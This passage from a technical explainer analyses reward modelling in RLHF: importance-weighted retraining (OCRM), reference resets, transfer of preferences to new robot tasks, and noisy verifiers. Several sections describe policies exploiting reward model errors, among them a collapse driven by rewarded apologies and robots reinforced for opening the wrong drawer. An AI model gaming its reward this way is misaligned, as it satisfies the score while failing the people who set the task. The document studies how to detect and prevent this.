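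The probability of a comparison is the probability of the prompt $x$, times the probabilities of the two responses, times the probability that the annotator prefers the winner. The first and last factors are the same under both policies and cancel, which leaves

$$w = \frac{\pi_i(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_i(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_1(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_1(y_l \mid x)}$$

where $y_w$ is the preferred response and $y_l$ the other. If the current policy is three times as likely as the initial one to write $y_w$ and a fifth as likely to write $y_l$, the weight is 0.6.

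The derivation assumes that annotators' preferences stay the same; otherwise, the last factor does not cancel. Engineers must also know how likely the original model was to write each response. They know this if they sampled the responses from their own model, but not if they downloaded a dataset of outputs from several systems, some of them closed. Ackermann and colleagues name this requirement as a limitation.

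Finally, the initial policy must be able to produce everything the current one produces. Language models formally meet this condition because they give every possible response a probability above zero, but a finite dataset may not include the kinds of responses the current policy produces. The experiments below used 278,496 comparisons, or about 557,000 responses. If the initial model shows some habit once in ten million responses, the dataset probably contains no example of it, and reweighting the data cannot add one.

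### Retraining in stages

In principle, the reward model needs new weights after every policy update, which would cost far too much. Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling (OCRM) approximates this in stages:

1. Train an ordinary reward model on comparisons of the initial policy's responses, as in standard RLHF.
2. Train the policy with PPO on 100,000 sampled responses, using a KL penalty towards the initial policy.
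3. Compute how likely the current policy is to write each of the old responses, turn the results into weights, and retrain the reward model on the old comparisons.
4. Run PPO for another 100,000 responses with the new reward model. The KL penalty now measures distance from the policy at the start of this stage, because the new reward model should be most accurate there. PPO's value network, which predicts average scores, and the optimiser's stored state both start afresh.

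Steps 3 and 4 can repeat. In the experiments, two stages mean one retraining and three stages mean two.

Ackermann and colleagues prove a bound on the error of the weighted fit $\tilde\theta$ compared with $\theta^*$, the best available reward model for the current policy. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\mathcal{L}_i(\tilde\theta) - \mathcal{L}_i(\theta^*) \le 4W\,\mathfrak{R}_N + W C \sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}}$$

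Here $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the average loss under the current policy, $N$ the number of comparisons, $C$ the largest possible loss on one comparison and $W$ the largest possible weight. The Rademacher complexity $\mathfrak{R}_N$ measures how easily the reward model can fit random labels, and it shrinks as $N$ grows. With enough data the bound goes to zero, whereas the unweighted fit can stay worse however many labels there are. But both terms are proportional to $W$ and typically shrink with the square root of $N$, so doubling the largest weight requires about four times as many comparisons for the same guarantee. The theorem bounds only the reward model's loss and does not guarantee that the policy will reach the optimum.

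### Why full weights are unusable

With language models, $W$ can become enormous or tiny, because the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or word fragments). If the current policy is 1.1 times as likely as the initial one to choose each token of a 50-token response, the ratio for the response is $1.1^{50}$, or about 117. If the same holds for the other response in the pair, the pair's weight is about 13,800. If the ratio were 0.9 per token for both responses, the weight would be about 0.00003.

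A few pairs then dominate the fit. Even in the poem example, the 100 weighted pairs carry about as much information as 16 equally weighted ones, by the usual formula $(\sum w)^2 / \sum w^2$. Large weights also loosen the error bound. With 278,496 comparisons and $\delta = 0.05$, its second term is 0.005$C$ if all weights are 1, but 71$C$ if the largest is 13,800. A bound above $C$ is uninformative because no loss can exceed $C$.

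A weaker KL penalty makes this worse because the importance weights then grow faster with reward. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) connects importance weighting to the optimal policy under a KL penalty, where a response's weight is proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$, with $r$ the reward and $\beta$ the penalty strength. At $\beta = 0.1$, one extra point of reward multiplies the weight by about 22,000.

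Two standard remedies accept some bias in exchange for less variance. Flattened weights raise $w$ to a power $\eta$ between 0 and 1. Relative weights compare the new distribution with a mixture of old and new:

$$w_\alpha = \frac{P_i}{\alpha P_1 + (1-\alpha) P_i} = \frac{w}{\alpha + (1-\alpha)\,w}$$

With $\alpha = 0.9$, this can never exceed 10. In the poem example, the choices give these results:

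| Weighting | Short pair | Long pair | Learned points per line |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2.20 |
| Full | 0.22 | 8 | −1.39 |
| Relative, $\alpha = 0.9$ | 0.24 | 4.71 | −0.77 |
| Flattened, $\eta = 0.5$ | 0.47 | 2.83 | 0.41 |
| Relative, then flattened with $\eta = 0.001$ | 0.999 | 1.002 | 2.19 |

The bottom row is the setting that Ackermann and colleagues used in their main language-model experiments, and here it corrects almost nothing. Real responses have far more extreme ratios, but the exponent compresses these too. A pair with a ratio of 13,800 gets a weight of 1.002, and no pair can get more, because relative weights are capped at 10 and $10^{0.001}$ is 1.0023. Weights can fall further, but they fall noticeably only for pairs that the policy has almost stopped producing. If the policy has become $e^{50}$ times less likely to write each response in a pair, the pair's weight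 is 0.90.

Ackermann and colleagues say their exponent roughly takes the geometric mean of the per-token ratios. For the 106-token responses in their chatbot experiments, that would require an exponent of about 0.009 per response. They used a smaller one, which flattened the weights considerably more than their description suggests.

### Results with a simulated judge

To measure true reward cheaply, the experiments used a "gold" reward model with 8 billion parameters in place of a human. The gold model labelled the training comparisons, a smaller reward model was trained on those labels, and the gold model then judged the trained policy's responses against reference responses. The two tasks were summarising Reddit posts and following short instructions as a chatbot. The policies came from two families of open models, Pythia and Qwen 2.5, whose sizes are given in billions of parameters (B).

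The baselines include direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model, and two methods discussed below, WPO and RLP-SPG. The table gives win rates in percent:

| Method | Pythia 1B, summaries | Qwen 1.5B, summaries | Pythia 2.8B, summaries | Pythia 6.9B, summaries | Pythia 1B, chatbot | Qwen 1.5B, chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
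| Before reinforcement learning | 17.8 | 31.6 | 28.1 | 27.5 | 12.5 | 39.3 |
| DPO | 43.7 | 76.1 | 64.8 | 70.3 | 12.4 | 67.6 |
| WPO | 47.0 | 77.1 | 64.5 | 71.5 | 10.9 | 64.5 |
| RLP-SPG | 57.1 | 72.8 | – | – | 23.6 | 60.8 |
| PPO (GRPO for 6.9B) | 62.9 | 80.5 | 47.3 | 64.9 | 21.3 | 66.1 |
| OCRM, two stages | 71.4 | 87.7 | 63.4 | 78.6 | 25.3 | 68.5 |
| OCRM, three stages | 73.6 | 89.6 | 75.4 | 79.8 | 24.5 | 69.5 |

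The first column averages three runs, each with its own initial policy and dataset. The standard deviation across these runs was 2.7 points for PPO and 1.7 for three-stage OCRM, so the 10.7-point gain is much larger than the variation between runs. The other columns show results from single runs. OCRM beats PPO in all of them, but by only about three points in the chatbot task, and on Qwen the plain DPO baseline comes within two points of OCRM.

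The gold model and the reward model that imitates it might resemble each other more than either resembles a person. As a partial check, Ackermann and colleagues repeated the Pythia 1B summarisation experiment with GPT-4.1 nano, a small commercial language model, as both labeller and judge. GPT-4.1 nano is a different kind of judge from the gold model, but it is still a simulated one. PPO won 57.0% of comparisons, two-stage OCRM 62.9% and three-stage OCRM 70.4%.

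Three-stage OCRM took slightly longer than PPO on eight GPUs, at 653 minutes against 549. The increase is small because most of the time goes into generating responses, and OCRM reuses existing responses for the reward model. OCRM still beat PPO with smaller sets of comparisons, although DPO and WPO did better when labels were very scarce.

### How much of the gain comes from the weights

OCRM changes several things at once, and the weights are nearly equal. Ackermann and colleagues tested some of the changes separately on Pythia 1B summaries, with one run each:

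| Version | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with the value network and optimiser reset | 60.0% |
| PPO with the KL reference moved, original reward model | 67.5% |
| OCRM, two stages | 68.6% |
| OCRM, three stages | 71.7% |

Moving the KL reference accounts for 7.9 of the 12.1 points that three-stage OCRM gained. The retrained reward model accounts for at most the other 4.2 points, and a difference of that size between single runs could be partly due to chance.

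Even those points may not come from weighting, because the comparison lacks a version that keeps the same stages, resets and moved reference but retrains the reward model with all weights equal to 1. Two reward models trained on the same comparisons make somewhat different mistakes, so switching to a new one might by itself remove errors that the policy had begun to exploit.

On a slightly different version of Pythia 1B, using only flattened weights, exponents of 0.001, 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03 gave win rates of 74.3%, 70.0%, 74.3% and 72.2%, compared with 64.4% for PPO. The win rate shows no visible trend over this thirtyfold increase in the exponent, which is indirect evidence that the weights did not cause most of the improvement.

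Ackermann and colleagues' evidence for full, unflattened weights comes from a toy problem in which the action was a point in a square and the reward model was a network with only four hidden units. Each retrained reward model was more accurate around the current policy, and after three stages the policy came close to the optimum while PPO stalled. The premises hold much better in this problem than they do for language, because such a small network is badly misspecified and the initial policy covers most of the square.

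In a follow-up, *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) studied moving the KL reference (a "reference reset") by itself. They kept the original reward model and trained with a variant of GRPO. Resets raised the summarisation win rate from 62.2% to 78.1% for Pythia 1B, from 68.5% to 76.4% for Pythia 2.8B and from 54.1% to 70.2% for Qwen 0.5B. They made almost no difference for Qwen 1.5B (82.5% and 82.0%). These results show that large gains are possible without reweighting, but not that resets alone beat OCRM, because the algorithm and tuning differ from the OCRM experiments.

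It is surprising that resets help at all. If every stage reaches its optimum, $k$ stages with penalty $\beta$ end at the same policy as one stage with penalty $\beta/k$:

$$\pi_{k+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_1(y \mid x)\, e^{k\, r_\theta(x,y)/\beta}$$

In the first section's example, the best policy wrote the flawed goldfish poem 1.5% of the time with $\beta = 0.2$. One reset and a second stage would be equivalent to $\beta = 0.1$, where the best policy wrote it 69% of the time. By this calculation, resets should make reward hacking worse, but in the experiments they did better than both a smaller $\beta$ from the start and a $\beta$ that fell on the matching schedule.

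Ackermann and colleagues (2026) attribute the difference to the path of training. They argue that reward hacking often exploits sharp peaks, where a slight change in the response causes a large change in the score. If the true reward varies smoothly, such peaks must be errors. In their runs, the policy's score rose quickly after each reset. Once it levelled off, the gradient shrank, and so did the reward model's loss on the policy's current outputs. Their proof assumes continuous actions, which language models do not have, and does not cover regions where the reward model is wrong but its score varies smoothly.

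They then penalised large gradients directly. On a chatbot task with Qwen 3B, the gradient penalty won 59.2% of comparisons, against 52.8% for an ordinary KL penalty with a fixed reference and 49.2% for reference resets. Resets are therefore not reliably better than a fixed reference.

Other explanations for resets do not involve reweighting. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) introduced resets because the KL term had come to dominate the training objective and the policy had almost stopped changing. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) shows that resets can preserve coverage, meaning that the policy does not lose the good responses the base model could already produce. The policy can then keep improving until it is optimal, if each stage is solved accurately enough.

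The results on how often to retrain also fit an explanation based on resets better than one based on weights. The theory behind OCRM favours frequent retraining, but Ackermann and colleagues (2025) got better results with 100,000 responses per stage than with fewer. They suspected that the cause was PPO's value network, which is inaccurate just after a reset. But longer stages also generally helped in the 2026 experiments, which used no value network.

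*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* adds another comparison on Pythia 1B summaries. A GRPO variant ended at 21.0% after its true performance collapsed, while the same algorithm with OCRM ended at 57.6% in one run. The plain version had peaked at 55.8% before the collapse, so most of OCRM's benefit came from preventing the collapse. That is still useful because engineers without a gold model can't easily tell when to stop training. The paper describes OCRM as retraining on outputs from the current policy, whereas the original method reuses old outputs, so the paper may have tested a different variant. The paper's own method reduces the influence of responses for which a small change in the reward model would reverse the direction of the update. It reached 60.0% without retraining the reward model, and 62.3% with OCRM added.

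### Other ways to follow the policy

Weighted preference optimisation (*WPO*; Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar idea to DPO. Because comparisons often come from other models, in this case including GPT-4 and Llama 2, it multiplies the loss on each pair by the current policy's probability of writing both responses, adjusted for length. Over five runs, the win rate on a chatbot benchmark rose from 20.6% to 24.4% for one model and from 28.2% to 33.8% for another.

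Ackermann and colleagues (2025) object that WPO leaves out the denominator of the importance weight. If the initial policy wrote response A 10% of the time and response B 1% of the time, and the current policy writes them 10% and 5% of the time, the correct weights are 1 for A and 5 for B. WPO, ignoring the length adjustment, uses 0.10 and 0.05, so B counts for half as much as A even though the data already contain ten times as many copies of A. WPO's weights are correct only if the initial policy was equally likely to write every response. However, unlike OCRM, WPO can be used when the original probabilities are unknown. In the OCRM experiments, WPO did slightly better than DPO on most summarisation models and slightly worse on both chatbots.

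Unlike the previous two methods, which add no responses to the dataset, Lang and colleagues' reward learning on policy (RLP) samples new responses from the trained policy and uses them without human labels. One version trains the reward model to represent two responses to the same prompt similarly, so that it relies less on superficial differences. The other, RLP-SPG, creates pseudo-labels by sampling ten responses to a prompt and grouping those with the same meaning. If the largest group is big enough, RLP-SPG labels a response from it as preferred and a response from another group as rejected. It then adds these pairs to the training data and retrains the reward model, followed by the policy.

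On a chatbot benchmark with simulated annotators, PPO won 46.8% of comparisons, the first version of RLP won 49.1% and RLP-SPG won 50.2%. Human judges ranked them in the same order, at 55.1%, 56.5% and 57.4%. In the OCRM experiments, which used a reimplementation, RLP-SPG did worse than PPO on three of four tests, and its results on Pythia 1B summaries varied widely between runs (a standard deviation of 9.7 points). The pseudo-labels may favour whatever the policy already does most. For example, if the policy writes ten poems about goldfish and seven only repeat "Goldfish", those seven form the largest group, and the reward model learns to prefer them.

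*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) gives the reward model access to the policy's internal activations during training, so that its scores can adapt as the policy changes. The paper describes a policy that exploited a reward model's high scores for apologies until training collapsed. The activations can help show that the policy has settled into such a pattern, but they contain no new information about what people prefer.

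Fresh human labels can correct a reward model as the policy moves away from the model's training data. In one version of the procedure in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of RLHF to text, researchers kept collecting comparisons during training and periodically retrained the reward model on them. This method needs neither the original sampling probabilities nor any overlap with the old data, and it can correct a habit that the initial policy never showed. However, it is slow and requires annotators to be available throughout training. Lang and colleagues point out that keeping label quality high over a long period takes considerable work.

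## Reusing preferences and pretrained models on new tasks

Fresh labels can keep a reward model accurate on one task, but the next task needs its own labels. A designer who has paid for hundreds of comparisons of table-clearing clips would rather not pay again for loading the dishwasher. Three things can carry over to the new task: value estimates, which record what each old policy achieves; preference labels, which record which old behaviour people preferred; and learned representations, which are the internal features a network built from earlier data.

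### Reusing value estimates

Values are cheap to reuse when tasks differ only in what they reward. Barreto and colleagues (2017), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features, $r = w \cdot \phi$, as the HSCOT teaching method did. For the table-cleaning robot, $\phi$ might count the patches of crumbs wiped and the plates put away in one step. The successor features of a policy $\pi$ are the discounted totals of these counts, starting with action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ afterwards:

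$$\psi^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\phi_0 + \gamma\phi_1 + \gamma^2\phi_2 + \cdots\right], \qquad Q^\pi(s,a) = w \cdot \psi^\pi(s,a)$$

The totals don't depend on $w$, so once the robot has learned them, it can calculate an old policy's value on a new task by multiplying and adding, without any new experience.

Suppose the robot has two old policies. The first would wipe 4 patches and put away 1 plate, and the second would wipe 1 patch and put away 3 plates. A new household cares twice as much about a plate as about a patch, so a patch has weight 1 and a plate has weight 2. The first policy is worth 4 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 6 and the second is worth 1 × 1 + 3 × 2 = 7, so the robot uses the second.

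Generalised policy improvement repeats this comparison at every step. The robot scores each action by the highest value any old policy gives it, then picks the action with the highest score. After putting away its three plates, the second policy might wipe only one more patch in the time left, while the first could wipe three. The robot then switches to the first policy and earns 6 + 3 = 9, more than either policy earns alone. Barreto and colleagues prove that, if the totals are exact, the combined policy is at least as good as every old policy in every state. It can still be far from optimal, and their bound on the shortfall grows with the distance between the new task's weights and those of the closest old task.

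The method works only if the dynamics stay the same, because the totals depend on the old environment's transitions. The features must also cover everything the new reward depends on. If no feature records whether the candlesticks moved, no choice of weights can penalise moving them. When both conditions hold, the new task needs few labels. With two features, for example, only the ratio of their weights affects which policy is best, and a few comparisons may be enough to estimate it.

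### Reusing preference labels

When nobody knows the features in advance, old comparisons can still give a new reward model a good starting point. Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, pretrain a preference model on earlier tasks by meta-learning, which looks for parameters that adapt quickly. A standard objective is

$$\min_\theta \sum_i L_i\big(\theta - \alpha \nabla L_i(\theta)\big)$$

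where $L_i$ is the preference loss on old task $i$. The expression in brackets is the model after one training step of size $\alpha$ on a few comparisons from that task, and the outer loss scores this adapted model on other comparisons from the same task. Ordinary pretraining would minimise $L_i(\theta)$ instead, which rewards a good compromise between the tasks even if it adapts badly to each of them.

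Hejna and Sadigh needed 20 times less feedback on new tasks in Meta-World, a collection of simulated robot-arm tasks, and also demonstrated the method on a real arm. However, the pretraining took 1.5 million labels, according to *PEARL* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2024). At the three to five seconds per comparison that contractors took in Christiano and colleagues' experiments, people would need 1,250 to 2,080 hours to provide them. If a new task would otherwise take 2,000 labels, the method saves 1,900, so it would take about 790 tasks to save as many labels as people provided for pretraining. The method makes more sense when a simulator can compute the pretraining labels from a known reward.

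PEARL needs far fewer old labels. It matches clips from the old task to unlabelled clips from the new one and copies the preferences across. Direct comparison of the clips is unreliable, since the two tasks may not even describe their states with the same number of variables. PEARL therefore compares distances within each task, using the Gromov-Wasserstein distance:

$$\min_T \sum_{i,i',j,j'} \big|d_s(x_i,x_{i'}) - d_t(y_j,y_{j'})\big|^2\, T_{ij}\,T_{i'j'}$$

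Here $x_i$ are the old clips, $y_j$ are the new clips, and $d_s$ and $d_t$ are the distances between clips within the old and new tasks, respectively. $T_{ij}$ measures how strongly $x_i$ matches $y_j$. In a good matching, clips that are far apart in one task match clips that are far apart in the other.

In the Meta-World experiments, the old task supplied two clips from a skilled policy and two from a random one. Suppose the skilled clips are 1 apart, the random clips are 3 apart, and every skilled clip is 6 from every random clip. The new task has four clips with the same distances between them, so one pair is 1 apart and the other is 3 apart. Matching the tighter pair to the skilled clips makes all the distances agree, while the reverse matching leaves the distance within each pair off by 2. PEARL then computes each new label as an average of the old labels, weighted by how well both clips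 match, and rounds it to 0 or 1, which labels the tighter pair as preferred.

This calculation does not identify which clips accomplished the task. In the example, the labels are right only if skilled behaviour is more uniform than failure in both tasks. If the new robot fails by getting stuck in the same place every time, its failures form the tighter pair and every label between the pairs is reversed.

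Because some matches will be wrong, PEARL also changes the reward model to output the mean and variance of a Gaussian for each step instead of a single reward. Training adds a second loss, computed on rewards sampled from these Gaussians, and a penalty that keeps the variances from shrinking to zero. If the predicted gap between two clips is 3 and the copied label is wrong, the ordinary loss pushes the gap towards the wrong label with a gradient of magnitude 0.95. If the sampled gap has a standard deviation of 3, the average gradient from the second loss is about 0.8. However, the ordinary loss on the means still applies, and in nine of the ten task pairs the second loss had only a tenth of the ordinary loss's weight. The Gaussians therefore do little to reduce a wrong label's effect directly, and may help mainly by adding noise that makes individual labels harder to memorise.

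These were the average success rates:

| Labels and reward model | Meta-World, 8 task pairs | All 10 task pairs |
|---|---|---|
| True labels from the new task, ordinary model | 91.7% | 83.8% |
| Labels copied by direct similarity, ordinary model | 38.1% | – |
| Labels copied by PEARL's matching, ordinary model | 76.5% | 71.2% |
| Labels copied by PEARL's matching, Gaussian model | 84.0% | 78.1% |

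Four old clips give six comparisons, while the models with true labels used 100 to 1,000 comparisons from the new task. About 75% of the copied labels were correct. Using 16 old clips instead of 4 barely changed this accuracy in two task pairs, so the errors came from the matching, and more old labels would not have fixed them. Results also varied between runs. Transfer from pressing a button to closing a door averaged 78.4%, with a standard deviation of 29.5 points.

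The Meta-World results understate how much feedback the new task needs. Liu and colleagues collected the unlabelled clips by running another preference-based algorithm on the new task, and that algorithm used 2,000 to 8,000 labels computed from the true reward. PEARL's reward model wasn't trained on those labels, but they helped produce its training clips. The two remaining task pairs are better evidence because their clips came from human operators. The success rates for lifting a cube were 74.4% with copied labels and 68.8% with true ones, and those for moving a can were 34.8% and 35.6%. These differences are within the variation between runs.

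### Reusing learned representations

Pretrained networks let a reward model start with features that nobody had to specify. A language model's reward head, the output layer that replaces next-word prediction, typically computes

$$r = w \cdot h + b$$

where $h$ is the list of numbers with which the network represents the prompt and response. This is the same weighted sum as in successor features. If $h$ has 4,096 entries, the head has only 4,097 numbers to learn. Pretraining on text has already made differences in topic, tone or consistency available in $h$, and the comparisons mainly determine how much each one counts. A distinction that $h$ doesn't contain is out of the head's reach, which is one reason why engineers usually fine-tune the rest of the network as well.

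For robots, the pretrained network is usually a vision-language model, which processes images or video together with text. Yu and colleagues describe two ways to get a reward from it. The model can measure how closely a camera image matches a written description of the task, or it can compare two images and produce a preference label for training a separate reward model. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) surveys 114 methods, including some that take the reward more directly from the model's output. In one, the model is shown a video's frames in shuffled order and estimates the percentage of the task completed in each, so that it can't simply raise its estimate over time. Another uses the probability the model assigns to the word "true" when asked whether the robot completed the task.

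Newer systems fine-tune the model to grade robot videos. In *FLORA*, NVIDIA researchers Leng, Man and colleagues (2026) released Flora-Rewarder, which gives each video a grade from 1 to 5. It turns the probabilities of the five grades into a continuous reward. If grades 3, 4 and 5 have probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, the average grade is 4.2, which becomes 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Robot datasets contain mostly successful demonstrations, so a model trained on them alone has little reason to give low scores. The systems below manufacture failures in different ways:

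- ReWiND, by Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *ReWiND*, plays part of a video backwards. A robot picking up a cup then seems to drop it, and the progress label falls accordingly. The model also learns to give zero progress to a video paired with an unrelated instruction.
- RoboReward, by Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, keeps the video and changes the instruction. A clip of a pepper going into a pot becomes a partial success at putting the pepper on a shelf. RoboReward also cuts successful videos short.
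- Robometer, by Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, adds comparisons between whole videos. A failed attempt is hard to label with a percentage at each moment, but it clearly ranks below a success at the same task.

Without the manufactured failures, the average error of the smaller RoboReward model rose from 0.85 to 1.45 grades. Robometer's evaluation measures ranking with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. On scenes outside its training data, Robometer scored 0.31 with progress labels alone, 0.54 when comparisons were added, and 0.64 when failed attempts were added as well. If there are no ties, a score of 0.64 means that 82% of pairs are in the right order.

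Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues also tested how much pretraining contributes. They replaced Robometer's pretrained vision-language model with an enlarged version of ReWiND's network and trained it on the same set of over a million robot and human videos. The ranking score fell from 0.64 to 0.01. The experiment does not isolate the effect of pretraining, because the replacement was smaller than the vision-language model, had a different design, and already used pretrained image and text encoders. However, it shows that training on a large robot dataset could not make up for the differences between the two models.

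General pretraining was not sufficient either. On a separate dataset of robot failures, the original vision-language model had a ranking score of 0.10 after fine-tuning. Robometer scored 0.44 before fine-tuning and 0.80 after fine-tuning on the same data. Most of the useful transfer in this test came from earlier training on robot rewards.

### Results on unseen tasks and robots

ReWiND learned from a large public robot dataset and five demonstrations of each of 20 Meta-World tasks. Zhang and colleagues evaluated it on 17 tasks with similar scenes but different motions, such as closing a door after training on opening one. It did up to 2.4 times as well as earlier methods on measures of reward quality, and its policies did twice as well as theirs in simulation. On a real two-armed robot, it improved pretrained policies fivefold. A person still had to signal each success during training, because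 the range of ReWiND's scores varied too much between unseen tasks for a fixed threshold to detect it.

Lee and colleagues trained a real robot arm on two tasks in settings that RoboReward had not seen. They compared its rewards with those of a person and of Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model specialised for robotics:

| Source of reward | Put toy monkey on towel | Open drawer |
|---|---|---|
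| None (before training) | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward, larger model | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

Each figure comes from 20 trials, so RoboReward and the person differ by two trials on the drawer task. RoboReward's accuracy varied across robots, with an average error of 0.67 grades over the whole benchmark but 1.39 on one two-armed robot.

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues collected new test videos at three institutions, using six kinds of robot or hand, three of which were not in Robometer's training data. In a separate real-robot experiment, training on Robometer's reward raised a policy's success rate from 20% to 85%, while training on RoboReward's reward raised it to 55%. On a two-stage task, the policy reached 70% with Robometer and stayed at 20% with RoboReward. RoboReward often gave the highest score for picking up the wrong object, which ended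 episodes early and reinforced the mistake.

Liang, Lin and colleagues later compared 27 evaluators on 1,117 videos of learned policies attempting 52 tasks on five robots. Most reward models ranked attempts less accurately here than on the Robometer test:

| Model | Robometer test | Learned-policy videos |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward, smaller model | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Robometer | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Flora-Rewarder | 0.72 | 0.57 |
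| GPT-6 Astra | 0.82 | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | – | 0.65 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | – | 0.70 |

The columns use different videos, so the drop may reflect harder failures as well as weaker transfer. The general-purpose models had no special training on robot rewards, yet they ranked whole attempts better than the specialised ones. Specialised training still helps with judging individual steps. Leng and colleagues found that Flora-Rewarder detected 53% of the half-second steps in which a robot failed, though it also marked about 11% of normal steps as failures. None of the general-purpose models detected more than 12% of the failed steps.

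Scores during an attempt are much less reliable than final scores. GPT-6.1 Sol, given the whole video, detected only 24% of the moments when a robot lost progress, though 74% of the setbacks it reported were real. The best specialised model using one camera detected 27%, but only 28% of its reported setbacks were real. The specialised models that detected more setbacks were even less precise. None of the 27 evaluators could report that the camera didn't show enough to judge. A policy trained on their moment-by-moment rewards could therefore keep credit for progress it had lost, for example after dropping a plate.

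### Tasks that look alike but reward opposite outcomes

All of this transfer depends on the old and new tasks sharing the structure that determines reward, and visual similarity is weak evidence that they do. Suppose a reward model has learned from comparisons for "open the door" to score the opening angle. If an engineer reuses it for "close the door", it will wrongly score a clip that ends with the door at 80° above one that ends at 10°. It will also misrank every other pair that ends at different angles, whereas guessing would rank half of them correctly. Researchers call this negative transfer, which means that transfer makes a model worse than starting without it.

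Fine-tuning must first undo the old preference. Suppose the score is $\theta$ times the angle as a fraction of 90°, and training on opening has left $\theta$ at 5. With a step size of 1 and one correct comparison of these two clips, the model needs eight gradient steps to rank them correctly, compared with one step for a model that starts at $\theta = 0$.

The representation transfers perfectly in this example because both tasks depend on the angle. Value estimates also remain correct once the weight on the angle changes sign, but if every old policy opens doors, the robot has no good policy to choose. A low matching cost in PEARL is no evidence that preferences transfer. If the clips for the two tasks show the same movements, all the distances agree and the cost is zero, yet every copied label is wrong.

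Liu and colleagues found that labels transferred better between similar tasks. Across ten task pairs, the accuracy of copied labels correlated at −0.67 with a learned measure of the distance between tasks. They also report weaker transfer to very different tasks, such as simulated locomotion. But none of the ten pairs had opposite preferred outcomes, so the correlation doesn't cover the door example.

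A model that takes the instruction into account can handle both door tasks, provided that the instruction changes its score enough. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, tested this with a cabinet. The instruction was to open the middle drawer, but the upper drawer was already slightly open and opening it further required almost the same movement. They trained simulated policies on several rewards, starting from 17.2% success and 14.1% wrong-drawer failures. The changes are in percentage points:

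| Reward used in training | Success | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward, larger model | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Simulator's true completion signal | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The failure also occurred on a real robot. Policies trained on Robometer's reward opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of trials, compared with 8.3% before training and 10.0% after training on the true signal. Their success rate still rose from 10.8% to 17.5%, so an engineer who tracked only that rate would have seen an improvement.

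Robometer's overall accuracy had also looked good, as it scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time. However, most failures were attempts that achieved very little. Successes outscored wrong-drawer attempts, which made up 17% of failures, only 54% of the time, barely better than chance. They outscored the remaining failures about 91% of the time, which raised the weighted average to 85% (0.17 × 0.54 + 0.83 × 0.91 ≈ 0.85).

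Optimising Robometer's reward can make wrong-drawer attempts more common even if they score lower than successes. Under the exact solution from the first section, weak optimisation makes an outcome more common if its average reward exceeds the average over all attempts. Robometer gave successes 0.64 on average, wrong-drawer attempts 0.61 and all attempts 0.32, which implies about 0.18 for the other failures. If every attempt scored its group's average, a KL penalty of $\beta = 0.5$ would raise successes from 17% to 30% of attempts and wrong-drawer attempts from 14% to 23%, while the other failures, which achieve little, would become less common.

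Luo and colleagues turned this into a check to run before training. An engineer collects 120 to 512 attempts from the initial policy, labels the wrong-object failures, and compares their average reward with that of the attempts these failures could replace. The check was correct in all nine of their studies, and they made seven of the predictions before training. In one cube-stacking task, it flagged one of three arrangements of the cubes. Training on Robometer's reward then raised the rate of wrong-cube stacks from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and reduced it to zero in the other two.

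When the check fails, optimising the reward less strongly only slows the problem down. Luo and colleagues propose changing the images that the reward model scores. After each simulated attempt, they return every object that the instruction doesn't name to its original position, then render the images again and score those. Opening the upper drawer then earns almost no reward. Success on the drawer task rose by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.9, close to the results with the true signal. The method needs no human labels, but it needs a simulator that can reset individual objects. A robot learning in a real kitchen would need another correction, such as training the reward model on examples of the right action applied to the wrong object.

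## Random errors in reward labels and how to correct for them

Robometer's errors with the wrong drawer followed a pattern, so training could make them more common. A policy can't learn to trigger random errors, but they still weaken the signal it learns from. For example, the letter check on the goldfish poem might fail one correct poem in five and pass one incorrect poem in ten, whatever else the poems contain. An engineer who knows these two rates can undo the errors' average effect with simple algebra.

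### A binary reward as a noisy channel

Let $r$ be the true reward, 1 for a correct output and 0 for an incorrect one, and let $\tilde r$ be the reward that the verifier gives. The verifier acts as a noisy channel. It turns a 0 into a 1 with probability $\rho_+$, the false-positive rate, and a 1 into a 0 with probability $\rho_-$, the false-negative rate. The average observed reward is then

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r] = \rho_+ + J\,r, \qquad J = 1 - \rho_+ - \rho_-$$

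For the letter check, $J$ is 1 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.7. Correct poems earn 0.8 on average and incorrect ones 0.1.

Policy gradient methods for language models usually subtract the average reward for the prompt. This removes $\rho_+$, which raises every poem's average reward equally, and leaves $J$ times the difference between the poem's true reward and the mean true reward. The average update therefore points in the same direction as with a perfect verifier, but is 70% as large. If $J$ is zero, the average update is zero too, and if $J$ is negative, training favours incorrect outputs.

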